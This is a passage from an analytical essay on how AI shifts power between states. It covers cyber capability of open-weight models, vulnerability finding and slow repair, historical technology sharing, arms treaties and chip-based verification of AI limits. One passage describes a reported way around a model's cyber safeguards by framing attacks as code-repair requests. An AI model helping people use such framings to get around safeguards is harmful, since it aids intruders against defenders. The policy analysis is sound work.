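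Open-weight models matter more for a defender's planning because their developers cannot control who uses them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

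If the lag of 4 to 7 months also held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026. Matching it could take longer because Mythos Preview was an unusually large step. But a defender that planned for ten months, which was typical of the slower cases in 2025, would probably have overestimated the time available. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* reported that AISI warned the shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare.

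### What defenders gained

The best evidence of a benefit comes from Anthropic, which sells the tools. According to its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the programme's first weeks. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

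Independent checks suggest that most of these findings are real. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 suspected flaws as serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of them and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, who had fixed 75, or 14%. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relays a count that includes minor flaws, with 1,596 reported and 97 fixed, or 6%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

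This matters for the scaling argument because Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula counts a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. If defenders fix only a fraction f of the flaws they find, the last part of the formula becomes (N − f × min(N, D)) / N. If both sides find all 10 flaws and f is 14%, the attacker has 8.6 usable flaws instead of none. When both sides put in equal effort, better search tools start to help the defender only if f is above one half, and below that every improvement in search favours the attacker.

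The 14% is an early figure, because maintainers normally have 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw and most of that period was still to come. Anthropic also thought it had missed some unannounced repairs. A serious flaw took about two weeks to fix on average. Companies that repaired their own code did better. Users of Claude Security, which runs on a weaker public model, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A company with paid engineers may therefore already be on the favourable side of one half, but a project that depends on two volunteers is not.

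None of these figures measures how many attacks failed because someone had fixed a flaw in time. The closest evidence is one case in which Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Defenders have clearly become much better at finding flaws, but it is unknown whether break-ins have become rarer or more expensive, which is what the offence-defence balance measures.

### When one skill serves both sides

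The June order shows how hard it is to write a rule that blocks attackers and spares defenders. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By the company's account, the method was mainly to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. A bank's engineer and an intruder who had copied the bank's software would both make that request, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart by the wording alone.

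A stricter filter blocks more intruders but also more engineers, and many users had already complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad. The safeguards were also imperfect. Testers had found no universal way to defeat them, but Anthropic thought someone eventually would.

Companies have responded by checking the user as well as the request. Security teams that pass Anthropic's verification can use models with fewer restrictions. This makes refusals more useful to honest defenders, but it also makes them another form of selective access, because the company or its government chooses who qualifies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that no laboratory can enforce a refusal once developers publish a model's weights.

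Restrictions on the public version also do little to reassure a rival state. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. A planner in Beijing who sees Fable, the public version, refuse to attack a network still doesn't know what an American agency could do with Mythos. Jervis's condition that states can tell defence from attack therefore fails, even if every agency that uses Mythos only repairs its own systems.

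The restricted skills also keep appearing in ordinary models. On one of Anthropic's cyber tests, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, while Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. Companies cannot confine these skills to a separate product for defenders, because the skills improve as models get better at writing software.

### Winners from selective access

Who benefits from early access depends on which software the partners repair. If someone fixes a flaw in Linux, which runs on servers worldwide, a hospital in Chengdu can install the repair as easily as one in Chicago. Such work has little effect on relative power between states that keep their systems up to date. If JPMorganChase fixes its own payment system, only the bank and its customers are safer.

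Countries whose organisations are outside the programme therefore get only some of the protection, and they get it later. Anthropic was trying to report flaws quickly, but maintainers were overloaded, and in May it held 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to them. A list of unrepaired flaws in widely used software is valuable to an attacker, and many governments are believed to stockpile such flaws. A state outside the programme has to consider that a rival's intelligence service might see the list first.

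Anthropic has said it intends to work with the US and allied governments to add partners. If the allied group repairs its systems before everyone else does, its members gain relative to outsiders, even though none of them has acquired a new weapon. Adding partners spreads the benefit more widely but gives more people a chance to misuse or leak the model.

### When a shield is a threat

Protection can increase the danger to others when both sides rely on the threat of retaliation. Each nuclear power is safe partly because its rival's cities are exposed. Jervis observed that this reverses the usual meanings of offence and defence. A system that protects cities is offensive because its owner could strike without fear of retaliation, while missiles on submarines are defensive because they are good for retaliation but poor at destroying the other side's missiles. This is one reason the United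 States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Russia's Poseidon torpedo suggests that even an imperfect missile defence can lead a rival to build new weapons.

The same reasoning applies to computer networks. Suppose A could gain 20 by attacking B's networks, but B would retaliate and do 30 in damage. A expects a net loss of 10, so it leaves B alone. A then uses AI to secure its own systems, which cuts the damage B can do from 30 to 3. An attack would now bring A a net gain of 17, so B is in more danger even though A's ability to attack has not improved.

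If B gets the same protection, A's possible gain falls from 20 to 2 and its loss from retaliation stays at 3, so A again does better to leave B alone. Defensive AI would therefore have to reach both sides at about the same time. The head start in Project Glasswing prevents this by design. It is meant to disadvantage criminals and other attackers, but it also disadvantages rival states.

A partial shift towards defence may also be worse than none. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They are best off when defence has a strong advantage, because a few arms are enough to deter an attack. When attack has a strong advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. States are worst off in between, when they have to arm heavily to keep the peace and any war is large. A policy that moved the world from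 a strong offensive advantage to a moderate one could therefore leave states worse off until defence improved further. The result concerns wars between armed states, so it is a weaker guide to cyberattacks, which often cost little and continue in peacetime.

### A lead that is harder to use

Suppose AI has raised A's power from 60 to 90 and B's from 40 to 60, and defence is so strong that an attacker needs three times its victim's power to conquer it. A still holds 60% of their combined power, and the gap between them has widened from 20 to 30. Stronger defence changes neither A's share nor the gap, but it takes away one important use of A's greater power, because A would need 180 to conquer B.

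A can still use its lead in other ways, such as offering B's allies better trade terms, refusing to sell B chips, or paying for a larger share of the world's research. B's defences at home don't help it in a dispute over what a third country will do.

Protection based on a cost ratio may also be temporary. If A's lead compounds, as it does in many runs of the RAND model, A may eventually reach 180 units while B still has 60. Stronger defence would still have given B time to adapt or find allies.

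Software could be an exception. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, extra effort does not help an attacker once the defender has found and fixed every flaw. A poor country with fully repaired software would be as safe from this kind of attack as a rich one. To stay safe, it would have to repair flaws faster than programmers introduced them and install each repair before attackers used the flaw. It would also need other defences against intruders who trick employees into handing over passwords.

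## Does sharing a technology keep relative positions unchanged?

A Linux security fix protects a hospital in Chengdu just as well as one in Chicago, because both can install it at almost no cost. If all of AI worked this way, a leading state could leave relative power unchanged by giving its AI to everyone. But most technologies require more of their recipients, and "sharing" can mean at least four different things.

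### Knowledge, access, products and income

| What the owner shares | Example | Can the owner take it back? | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Published methods, training for engineers | No | Equipment, materials and enough skilled people |
| Access | Use of a model that runs in the owner's data centres | Yes, at once | Internet connections, skills and the owner's continued consent |
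| Products | A model's weights, a reactor, a database | Rarely, but it can withhold fuel, parts and new versions | Electricity, machines and people to run them |
| Income | Part of the profits from AI | Only future payments | Something useful to buy |

Suppose states A and B, with 60 and 40 units of power, get the same model on the same day. A's firms have chips, engineers and well-kept records, so the model raises A's output and power by 10%. B's firms have few of these, so B gains only 2%. A now has 66 units and B has 40.8. Although access was equal, A's share of their combined power has risen from 60% to 61.8%, and the gap has grown from 20 units to 25.2.

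If A had kept the model to itself, its share would have reached 62.3%. Sharing therefore prevented only about a fifth of the shift. B is still better off with the model, but it would need to gain 10% to keep its share of power and 15% to keep the gap at 20. For B to gain that much, A would have to help with B's complements as well as share the model.

Sharing can also weaken the leader's relative position. If B has a severe shortage of doctors and engineers, and the model can do much of their work, B might gain 20% while A gains 10%. B would then have 48 units, and A's share would fall to 57.9%.

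### Faster arrival, lighter use

Earlier technologies suggest that B's small gain is the more common result. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) distinguish adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, from intensity of use, how much people there use it once it has arrived. Over two centuries, the gap between rich and poor countries narrowed in adoption lags but widened in intensity of use.

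Suppose a technology raises a country's income by half when people use it fully. If a poor country gets it 50 years late but eventually uses it as much as rich countries do, the country falls behind for several decades and then recovers its position. If it gets the technology only 5 years late but uses it a tenth as much, its income rises by 5% and it stays behind.

Comin and Mestieri found that differences in how long countries took to adopt technologies explain a significant part of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century, and that differences in how intensively countries used those technologies explain the divergence in the twentieth. In an earlier working paper, they estimated that these two differences together account for 80% of the income divergence between rich and poor countries since 1820.

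The growth model behind that figure takes the patterns of adoption as given, so if war, colonial rule or bad schools kept people from using machines, their effects count towards the 80%. The estimate is good evidence that low use and low income went together, but it doesn't show that a donor could have closed most of the gap by supplying more machines. It also compares rich and poor countries, so it is weaker evidence about two great powers, although Japan's weak use of computers in the 1990s suggests that rich countries can underuse technology too.

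### Who uses AI

According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity took 40 and the internet took 20. AI has arrived faster, with middle-income countries producing half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. However, roughly three-quarters of the world's people live in those countries, so use per person was still much lower than in rich countries.

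Microsoft publishes the most regular figures on AI use. It uses data from its own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access, to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which covers 147 economies, and reports a strong correlation between AI use and GDP. The figures below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and, for the latest quarter, from The Korea Times' *Korea's AI adoption rate over 40%, ranks 12th place globally* (2026). "Global North" means the wealthy industrialised countries and "Global South" the developing ones.

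| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap | South's rate relative to the North's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 57% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 57% |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 56% |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 56% |

Microsoft wrote in May that AI adoption was growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South. This is true in percentage points, since adoption rose by 2.8 points in the North and 1.3 in the South. Relative to where each started, adoption grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South, so the ratio between them hardly changed, but the South is not catching up on either measure.

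Much of the difference seems to come from complements to AI, such as digital skills. By Microsoft's figures, 70.1% of people in the North have basic digital skills, against 48.2% in the South. If only these people use AI, 39% of them use it in the North and 32% in the South. The South's rate among them would then be 81% of the North's, compared with 56% when people without these skills are included. This doesn't prove that computer lessons would close most of the gap, because people with digital skills also tend to have office jobs in which AI is useful.

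A foreign developer can sometimes supply a complement that a country lacks. On a general-knowledge test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered 70% of questions correctly in English and 50% in Japanese, while its later GPT-4o answered 89% and 80% correctly. Microsoft cites models' better language skills as one reason the share of people using AI rose by 34% in Japan and 43% in South Korea between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. These gains depended partly on what an American company chose to improve.

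Microsoft's measure is a poor guide to national power. The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, ranked only 21st in early 2026, with 31.3% of people using AI, while the United Arab Emirates ranked first with 70.1%. The measure also counts a student who asks a chatbot for one recipe the same as an engineer who runs coding agents all day. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, so they are least reliable for some of the most important rivalries.

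Other organisations measure different things but find a similar pattern. In September 2025, Anthropic compared each country's share of the use of its model Claude with its share of the world's working-age people. The ratio was 4.6 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. These figures cover only Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) used a survey for its *Human Development Report 2025*. About two-thirds of respondents in less developed countries expected to use AI for education, health or work within a year, though this measures expectations more than use.

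Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) simulated AI's effect on growth in *The Global Impact of AI* (2025). In their model, AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better access to AI and better preparation for it narrowed the difference but were unlikely to remove it.

The World Bank's estimates of the share of jobs AI could affect are more even across countries. Rediff's *World Bank* (2026) reports that AI could make workers meaningfully more productive in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies and 18.7% in high-income ones. But 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries are at risk of automation, compared with 4.5% elsewhere. Rich and poor countries could gain in similar proportion if AI mainly helps people do their jobs. If it mainly replaces workers, firms in rich countries can save far more labour, and their economies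 will pull ahead as long as the displaced workers find other work.

People in the North and South also use AI for different purposes. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reports that people in the North mostly look for information and recommendations, while learning and new skills are prominent uses in the South. If that learning lasts, AI could help build the complements the South lacks. Nairametrics' *Microsoft warns Africa risks becoming AI consumer, cites weak adoption* (2026) reports a World Bank finding that formal businesses in Nigeria had reached levels of AI adoption comparable to those in the United States. Most Nigerians work outside such businesses, so use across the whole population could still be low, but the finding shows that some firms in a poor country can adopt AI quickly.

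### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that countries should share the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied research reactors and fuel, published work it had kept secret and trained foreign scientists. In return, recipients promised to use what they received for peaceful purposes. The United States wanted influence, customers for its nuclear industry and a better image for its atomic programme.

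India gained more than most recipients because it already had a strong group of nuclear scientists under the physicist Homi Bhabha. Canada gave India a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed. American laboratories trained Indian scientists, and published American methods helped India design a plant to separate plutonium from used fuel. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from the Canadian reactor.

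Most recipients never built a bomb. Many did not want one, and others lacked the engineers or the money. The programme therefore changed relative power mainly where a state had the engineers, the money and a motive. It helped India against Pakistan and China, which was not its purpose. The form of sharing also mattered. After 1974 the United States stopped supplying fuel for an Indian power station and India had to get it from France, but nobody could take back what Indian scientists had learned about plutonium.

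### Civilian GPS

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American military satellites whose signals let a receiver work out where it is. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, and President Reagan announced that civilian aircraft would be able to use GPS, free of charge, once it was ready. The United States shared the signal but kept control of the satellites. It also deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres, until President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000.

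GPS benefited shipping companies, farmers and phone users everywhere. RTI International, a research institute, estimated in 2019 that it had brought the American private sector about $1.4 trillion in benefits since the 1980s. Nobody has a comparable figure for the rest of the world, so it is unclear whether the United States gained more than its share.

The United States kept most of its military advantage. Its forces use encrypted signals, and it can deny the civilian GPS signal to users in a particular region. Export rules also required ordinary receivers to shut down at missile speeds and altitudes. By Indian accounts, the United States refused to provide GPS data when India fought Pakistan at Kargil in 1999. India later built its own regional system, Europe built Galileo, and China completed its global system, BeiDou, in 2020. These governments already had free access to GPS but spent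 billions on alternatives because they did not want their armies to depend on American consent.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In March 1983, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to develop a shield against nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union feared that the United States could attack safely from behind such a shield. To remove that danger, Reagan promised at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 to share the shield, and he proposed that both countries give up their ballistic missiles over ten years.

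Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, replied that he could not take the offer seriously, because the United States was unwilling to share oil equipment, machine tools or even milking machines. The talks failed because he would not agree to tests of the shield outside laboratories. The United States shared nothing, and neither side gained from the offer.

Gorbachev's doubts were reasonable even if Reagan was sincere. The Soviet Union would have given up weapons over the following ten years in exchange for a promise to share a technology that did not yet exist, and Reagan would leave office in just over two years. Suppose the deal would have left the Soviet Union 20 units better off if the United States kept its promise and 80 units worse off if it did not. Gorbachev should then have accepted only if he thought a future president was more than 80% likely to keep the promise.

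Even if the United States had kept its promise to share the shield, it might still have gained an advantage. It would have known the shield's weaknesses better than anyone, and the Soviet Union, which struggled to make good computers, would have had to build and maintain a copy.

### Nuclear safety

Rivals have shared technology more successfully when an accident on one side would also hurt the other. A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from exploding until someone enters a code. In the early 1960s American officials told the Soviet Union about the idea, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. Both countries became safer, and the effect on relative power was probably small because a lock does not make a missile fly further. However, a government that trusts its locks may be willing to keep more weapons ready to fire.

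But the United States declined to help China with such locks in the 1990s. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had also decided against sharing them with Pakistan, although it was spending almost $100 million on other measures to secure Pakistan's weapons. American officials worried about revealing too much about their own weapons, and Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable their arsenal.

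In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that a shared interest in safety is not enough for states to share this kind of technology if it is complicated. Anyone can explain in a speech that weapons should have locks, but experts helping to design a lock for a particular warhead have to exchange tacit skill without giving away secrets. They can do so only if they have learned to trust each other through earlier work. American and Russian weapons laboratories built such trust in the 1990s and worked together to secure Russian plutonium. Similar exchanges between American and Chinese laboratories ended after a congressional committee accused China of nuclear espionage in 1999.

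Civilian nuclear cooperation with China shows how sharing can help both sides and still change their positions. When it began, China was a latecomer in nuclear science, power and safety, and the United States was pre-eminent in all three, according to Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Pan argues in an article for the American Foreign Service Association that both countries benefited. The American company Westinghouse sold China its AP1000 reactor, and China is now building its own version next to the American-designed units at Haiyang. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* attributes the success of China's nuclear industry in considerable part to the systematic acquisition of foreign technology, and warns that China can use reactor exports to make other countries dependent on it. Both accounts can be right,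 because two countries can both benefit even if one gains more.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the example of the locks to AI. The United States might want to make Chinese AI safer to protect itself, but doing so could also make that AI more capable. This is harder to avoid with AI than with warheads. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more useful. RAND therefore considers it safer to discuss how to manage risks and report incidents than to cooperate on technical matters. But if Ding is right about trust, governments that avoid all technical contact now may struggle to help each other in an emergency.

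### Open-weight models

Open-weight models avoid the main weakness of GPS as a shared technology. A country that has downloaded a model can run it on its own machines, adapt it to local languages and keep it if relations with the developer's government break down. The World Bank sees an advantage in having only a few companies build the most advanced models, because other countries can customise existing models without spending billions to build their own.

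Open release can also narrow the leader's advantage. The best open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, and a leading state that already has better models gains little from the open ones. Suppose A's closed models have already raised its power from 60 to 66. A slightly worse open model adds nothing to A's power, but if it raises B's by 5%, from 40 to 42, A's share falls from 62.3% to 61.1%.

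A country can run only as many copies of an openly released model as its chips allow. Open release may therefore help China or France catch up with the United States while leaving poorer countries further behind all three.

A country that receives a model's weights also remains dependent on the developer, because the weights do not come with the data, chips and experience that produced them. If the developer keeps its next model private, a recipient that has learned only to run models will fall behind again. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) recommends that developing countries first adopt existing AI tools, then adapt them, and only later try to advance the technology, so that they avoid costly attempts to copy advanced AI too early. This is sensible advice for a country that wants to raise its income, but for many years the best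 models would still be produced where they are now.

Hostile users can download an open model too. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an early version of Llama, a model from the American company Meta, for intelligence work. That version was already out of date, and nobody has shown that the military gained much from it. Criminals can also use open models, which is most dangerous for states with weak defences.

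### Free scientific tools

AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Determining one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2021 the company and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory opened a free database of AlphaFold's predictions, which grew to more than 200 million structures the following year. According to Google DeepMind, more than three million researchers in over 190 countries had used AlphaFold by late 2025, including over a million in low- and middle-income countries.

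This is close to the best case for sharing a product. A biologist in Nairobi can look up a malaria protein as easily as one in Boston, using an ordinary computer and no AI chips of her own. Copies of the database exist in many places, so no government could easily withdraw it. The direct risk of misuse also seems fairly low, since making a weapon from knowledge of a protein's shape would take several more difficult steps.

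But finding a protein's structure is only an early step in developing a drug. Suppose a new drug costs 100 units to develop, including 5 for finding structures, and the database removes that cost. Every country saves the same 5 units, but only those that can pay the other 95, mostly for laboratory work and clinical trials, will have a drug to sell. The database therefore does more to reduce inequality between countries in biologists' work than in the pharmaceutical industry.

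The owner can also share less when a tool gains commercial value. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in 2024, it first let outside researchers use the system only through a website, with a daily limit. Six months later, it released the code for non-commercial use and gave the weights only to academics who applied. Meanwhile, its sister company Isomorphic Labs used the technology to design drugs. Outside researchers could still use everything in the old database, but they no longer had equal access to the newest method.

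### Computing power and income

A country that lacks computing power could borrow it. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to help countries get computing power, data and training. Sharing computing power helps countries that can download open-weight models but lack the computing power to use them. A provider of computing power can also watch for misuse and cut off a dangerous user, which a company cannot do once it has published a model's weights.

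A country that can cut off a dangerous user can also cut off a rival. The American order of June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, showed how quickly access can end. A revocable offer can even leave a country worse off than no offer. Suppose country B has 10 units of computing power and would build 5 more on its own. Country A lends it 10, so B decides not to build. If A later withdraws the loan, B has 10 units instead of 15. B can protect itself by building anyway, as Europe did with Galileo, but then it pays to duplicate capacity it can already use.

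Shared income gives the recipient more choice. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous, for example above 1% of the world's output. That is over a trillion dollars a year, far more than any company earns now, so signing costs a company little. The proposal is meant to spread the benefits of AI widely, not to keep relative power fixed. A payment of $100 to every person in the world would add more than 3% to India's annual income but only about 0.2% to Canada's.

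Governments could in principle choose payments that keep relative power fixed. If AI raises state A's power from 60 to 90 and state B's from 40 to 50, a transfer of 6 units would leave A with 84 and B with 56, which restores A's share to 60%. A transfer of 10 would leave them with 80 and 60, which restores the gap of 20. In both cases, each state would still be stronger than before AI. The calculation assumes that a payment adds as much power to B as it takes from A. If a shortage of engineers let B gain only half a unit of power for each unit A gave up, A would have to give up about 8.6 units to restore the shares.

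A would be paying B, a rival that could spend the money on arms. Payments to poor countries that do not threaten A would be less risky, but they would not preserve the balance with B. B would also have to trust A to keep paying every year, even after AI had made A strong enough to stop without fearing the consequences.

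## Can states agree to hold relative positions fixed while AI develops?

If a leading state cannot credibly promise to keep compensating a rival, the two could instead agree on their relative positions and limit what each builds. Five naval powers tried this in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which remains the clearest attempt to fix relative power by agreement.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

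The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy each accepted separate limits on the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and their aircraft carriers.

| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

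The treaty allowed Japan 60% of the American tonnage in capital ships, a gap of 210,000 tons. Because it fixed the totals, it preserved both the ratio and the gap. The signatories also agreed to stop building capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions. The United States, Britain and Japan scrapped dozens of old or unfinished ships.

The negotiators first had to settle the existing ratio between their fleets. Japan's navy wanted 70% of the American tonnage, while the American delegation counted ships under construction and arrived at 60%. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, so the United States knew Japan would accept 60%. In return for Japan's agreement, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. A fleet loses strength far from home, so Japan could still expect to be the stronger power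 in its own waters.

Whether the treaty favoured Japan depends on what would have happened without it. The American economy was several times larger than Japan's, and Japan's chief delegate, Kato Tomosaburo, thought his country would do worse in an unlimited race. The treaty kept the relative strength of the two fleets close to what it was in 1921, but the United States gave up the large lead it could have built in such a race. Congress might have refused to fund that lead anyway.

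The treaty had no inspectors, but a country could hardly hide a battleship, because battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign naval attachés could watch. Smaller violations were easier to hide. Italy built cruisers more than a tenth over the 10,000-ton limit, and the British worked this out only when one of them came to Gibraltar for repairs in 1936.

Navies then competed in ships whose numbers the treaty did not cap. It limited the size and guns of each cruiser but not total cruiser tonnage, so navies built many cruisers just within the limits. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on a total, and the main naval powers agreed on one only in London in 1930. Japan also designed a small carrier, *Ryujo*, at 8,000 tons, because carriers under 10,000 tons did not count toward the limit on total carrier tonnage. The treaty did not limit the quality of carrier aircraft or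 the training of their pilots, and by 1941 these mattered more than battleship tonnage.

Many Japanese officers had always resented the 60% ratio, and they gained influence after Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and then demanded the same limits as the United States and Britain. The limits expired at the end of 1936, after holding the balance in battleships for almost fifteen years. They worked only as long as Japan preferred its assigned position to an arms race.

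### The Baruch Plan and Intelsat

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. Its inspectors would be able to enter any country, and no great power would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

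The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If American leaders had then changed their minds, the Soviet Union would have been years further behind. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban and destroy the weapons and then set up controls. That would have left the United States without bombs before it could check whether anyone else was making them.

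Even if both countries had fully complied, they would not have been equal, because American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb. The UN commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent. Soviet physicists had started their first reactor five days before the vote.

Intelsat avoided the problem of disarmament because its members were building something new. In 1964 a group of mostly Western countries agreed to jointly own a global system of communications satellites. The American company Comsat managed the system and at first held about 61% of it. Comsat could block any decision but needed other members' votes to pass important ones. An agreement that took effect in 1973 tied each member's share to its use of the satellites, and by the mid-1980s the American share had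 fallen to roughly a quarter.

In 2025, Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought proposed Intelsat as a model for developing AGI jointly. Intelsat's history suggests that a leading country will share ownership if it keeps control in the early years, and that its partners will accept a smaller share at first if they can expect a larger one later. But the Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik. A joint AI project among the United States and its allies could likewise settle each member's share while widening the group's lead over China. AGI might also give its owners much more power over one another than a satellite that relays telephone calls does.

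### Why AI is harder to inspect than a battleship

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why states can agree to limit some technologies and not others. Nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe argue that agreement depends on how easily outsiders can tell these uses apart, and on how far the technology has spread through the civilian economy and the armed forces.

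States need little information to detect cheating when outsiders can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, as they can tell a battleship from a cargo ship. Uranium enrichment is harder to monitor because the same machines can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside the plants. States can tolerate these inspections because enrichment takes place at a small number of sites, and an inspector who visits one learns little about the rest of the country.

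Agreement is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widely used. Inspectors then need extensive access to detect cheating, and that access exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a dead zone for cooperation.

Limits on AI seem hard to verify without exposing secrets. A data centre that trains a model to write software may also be training it to break into networks. To find out, an inspector would have to examine the code, the data and the model, all of which a rival would want to copy. Suppose two states would each gain 20 from limiting dangerous AI, but an inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would reveal secrets worth 30 to the inspected state. Neither would agree, even if both sincerely wanted the limit. An agreement becomes possible if compliance can be checked in a way that reveals secrets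 worth less than 20.

### Chips that could check an agreement

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes placing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. This processor would have access to all the data and instructions that enter or leave the AI chip. It could then use a secret key to sign a statement about them without disclosing them.

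Processors in different enclosures could combine their records. A state could prove, for example, that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or anything about the method. If someone tried to open an enclosure, the device would erase its keys, and it could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

The devices could also enforce rules. For example, the processor might halt a very large training run until several states approved it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each device could stop working unless it received regular updates, such as every three months, so that states could change the rules as AI changed.

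Who approves the rules would itself affect relative power. If the United States and China could each veto large training runs, the state that was behind would have a reason to refuse every run the leader proposed, and the leader could refuse the other's runs in return. Joint approval might then become an indefinite pause. If a majority could decide, a state that expected to be outvoted would not join. A state that could block an update might also threaten to shut down its rival's data centres. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a basic set of rules for the devices to fall back on.

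Some components already exist. Confidential computing, which encrypts data while a chip processes it, was on sale when Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025. Nvidia's version did not yet work across the many chips needed to train a large model, but the company had suggested that the next generation would. The enclosure that could resist a determined government, the rules for approving training runs and the international body to oversee them were still proposals. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was technically feasible but expected early versions to be less secure.

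Rivals would also have to trust the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied there were any. Aarne and Petrie note long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. One solution they propose is to put two guarantee processors in each device, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. Neither bloc would then have to trust the other's processor, though both would still have to trust the enclosure.

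They also propose that inspectors at chip factories test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a state tried to slip in n compromised devices, the chance that inspectors would test at least one of them is

1 − 0.999^n.

The chance of detection is 63% for 1,000 compromised devices and over 99% for 5,000, but only about 10% for 100. The method works best against a state secretly training a large model, because that would take thousands of chips. Stealing a finished model might take only one compromised device, which inspectors would almost certainly miss.

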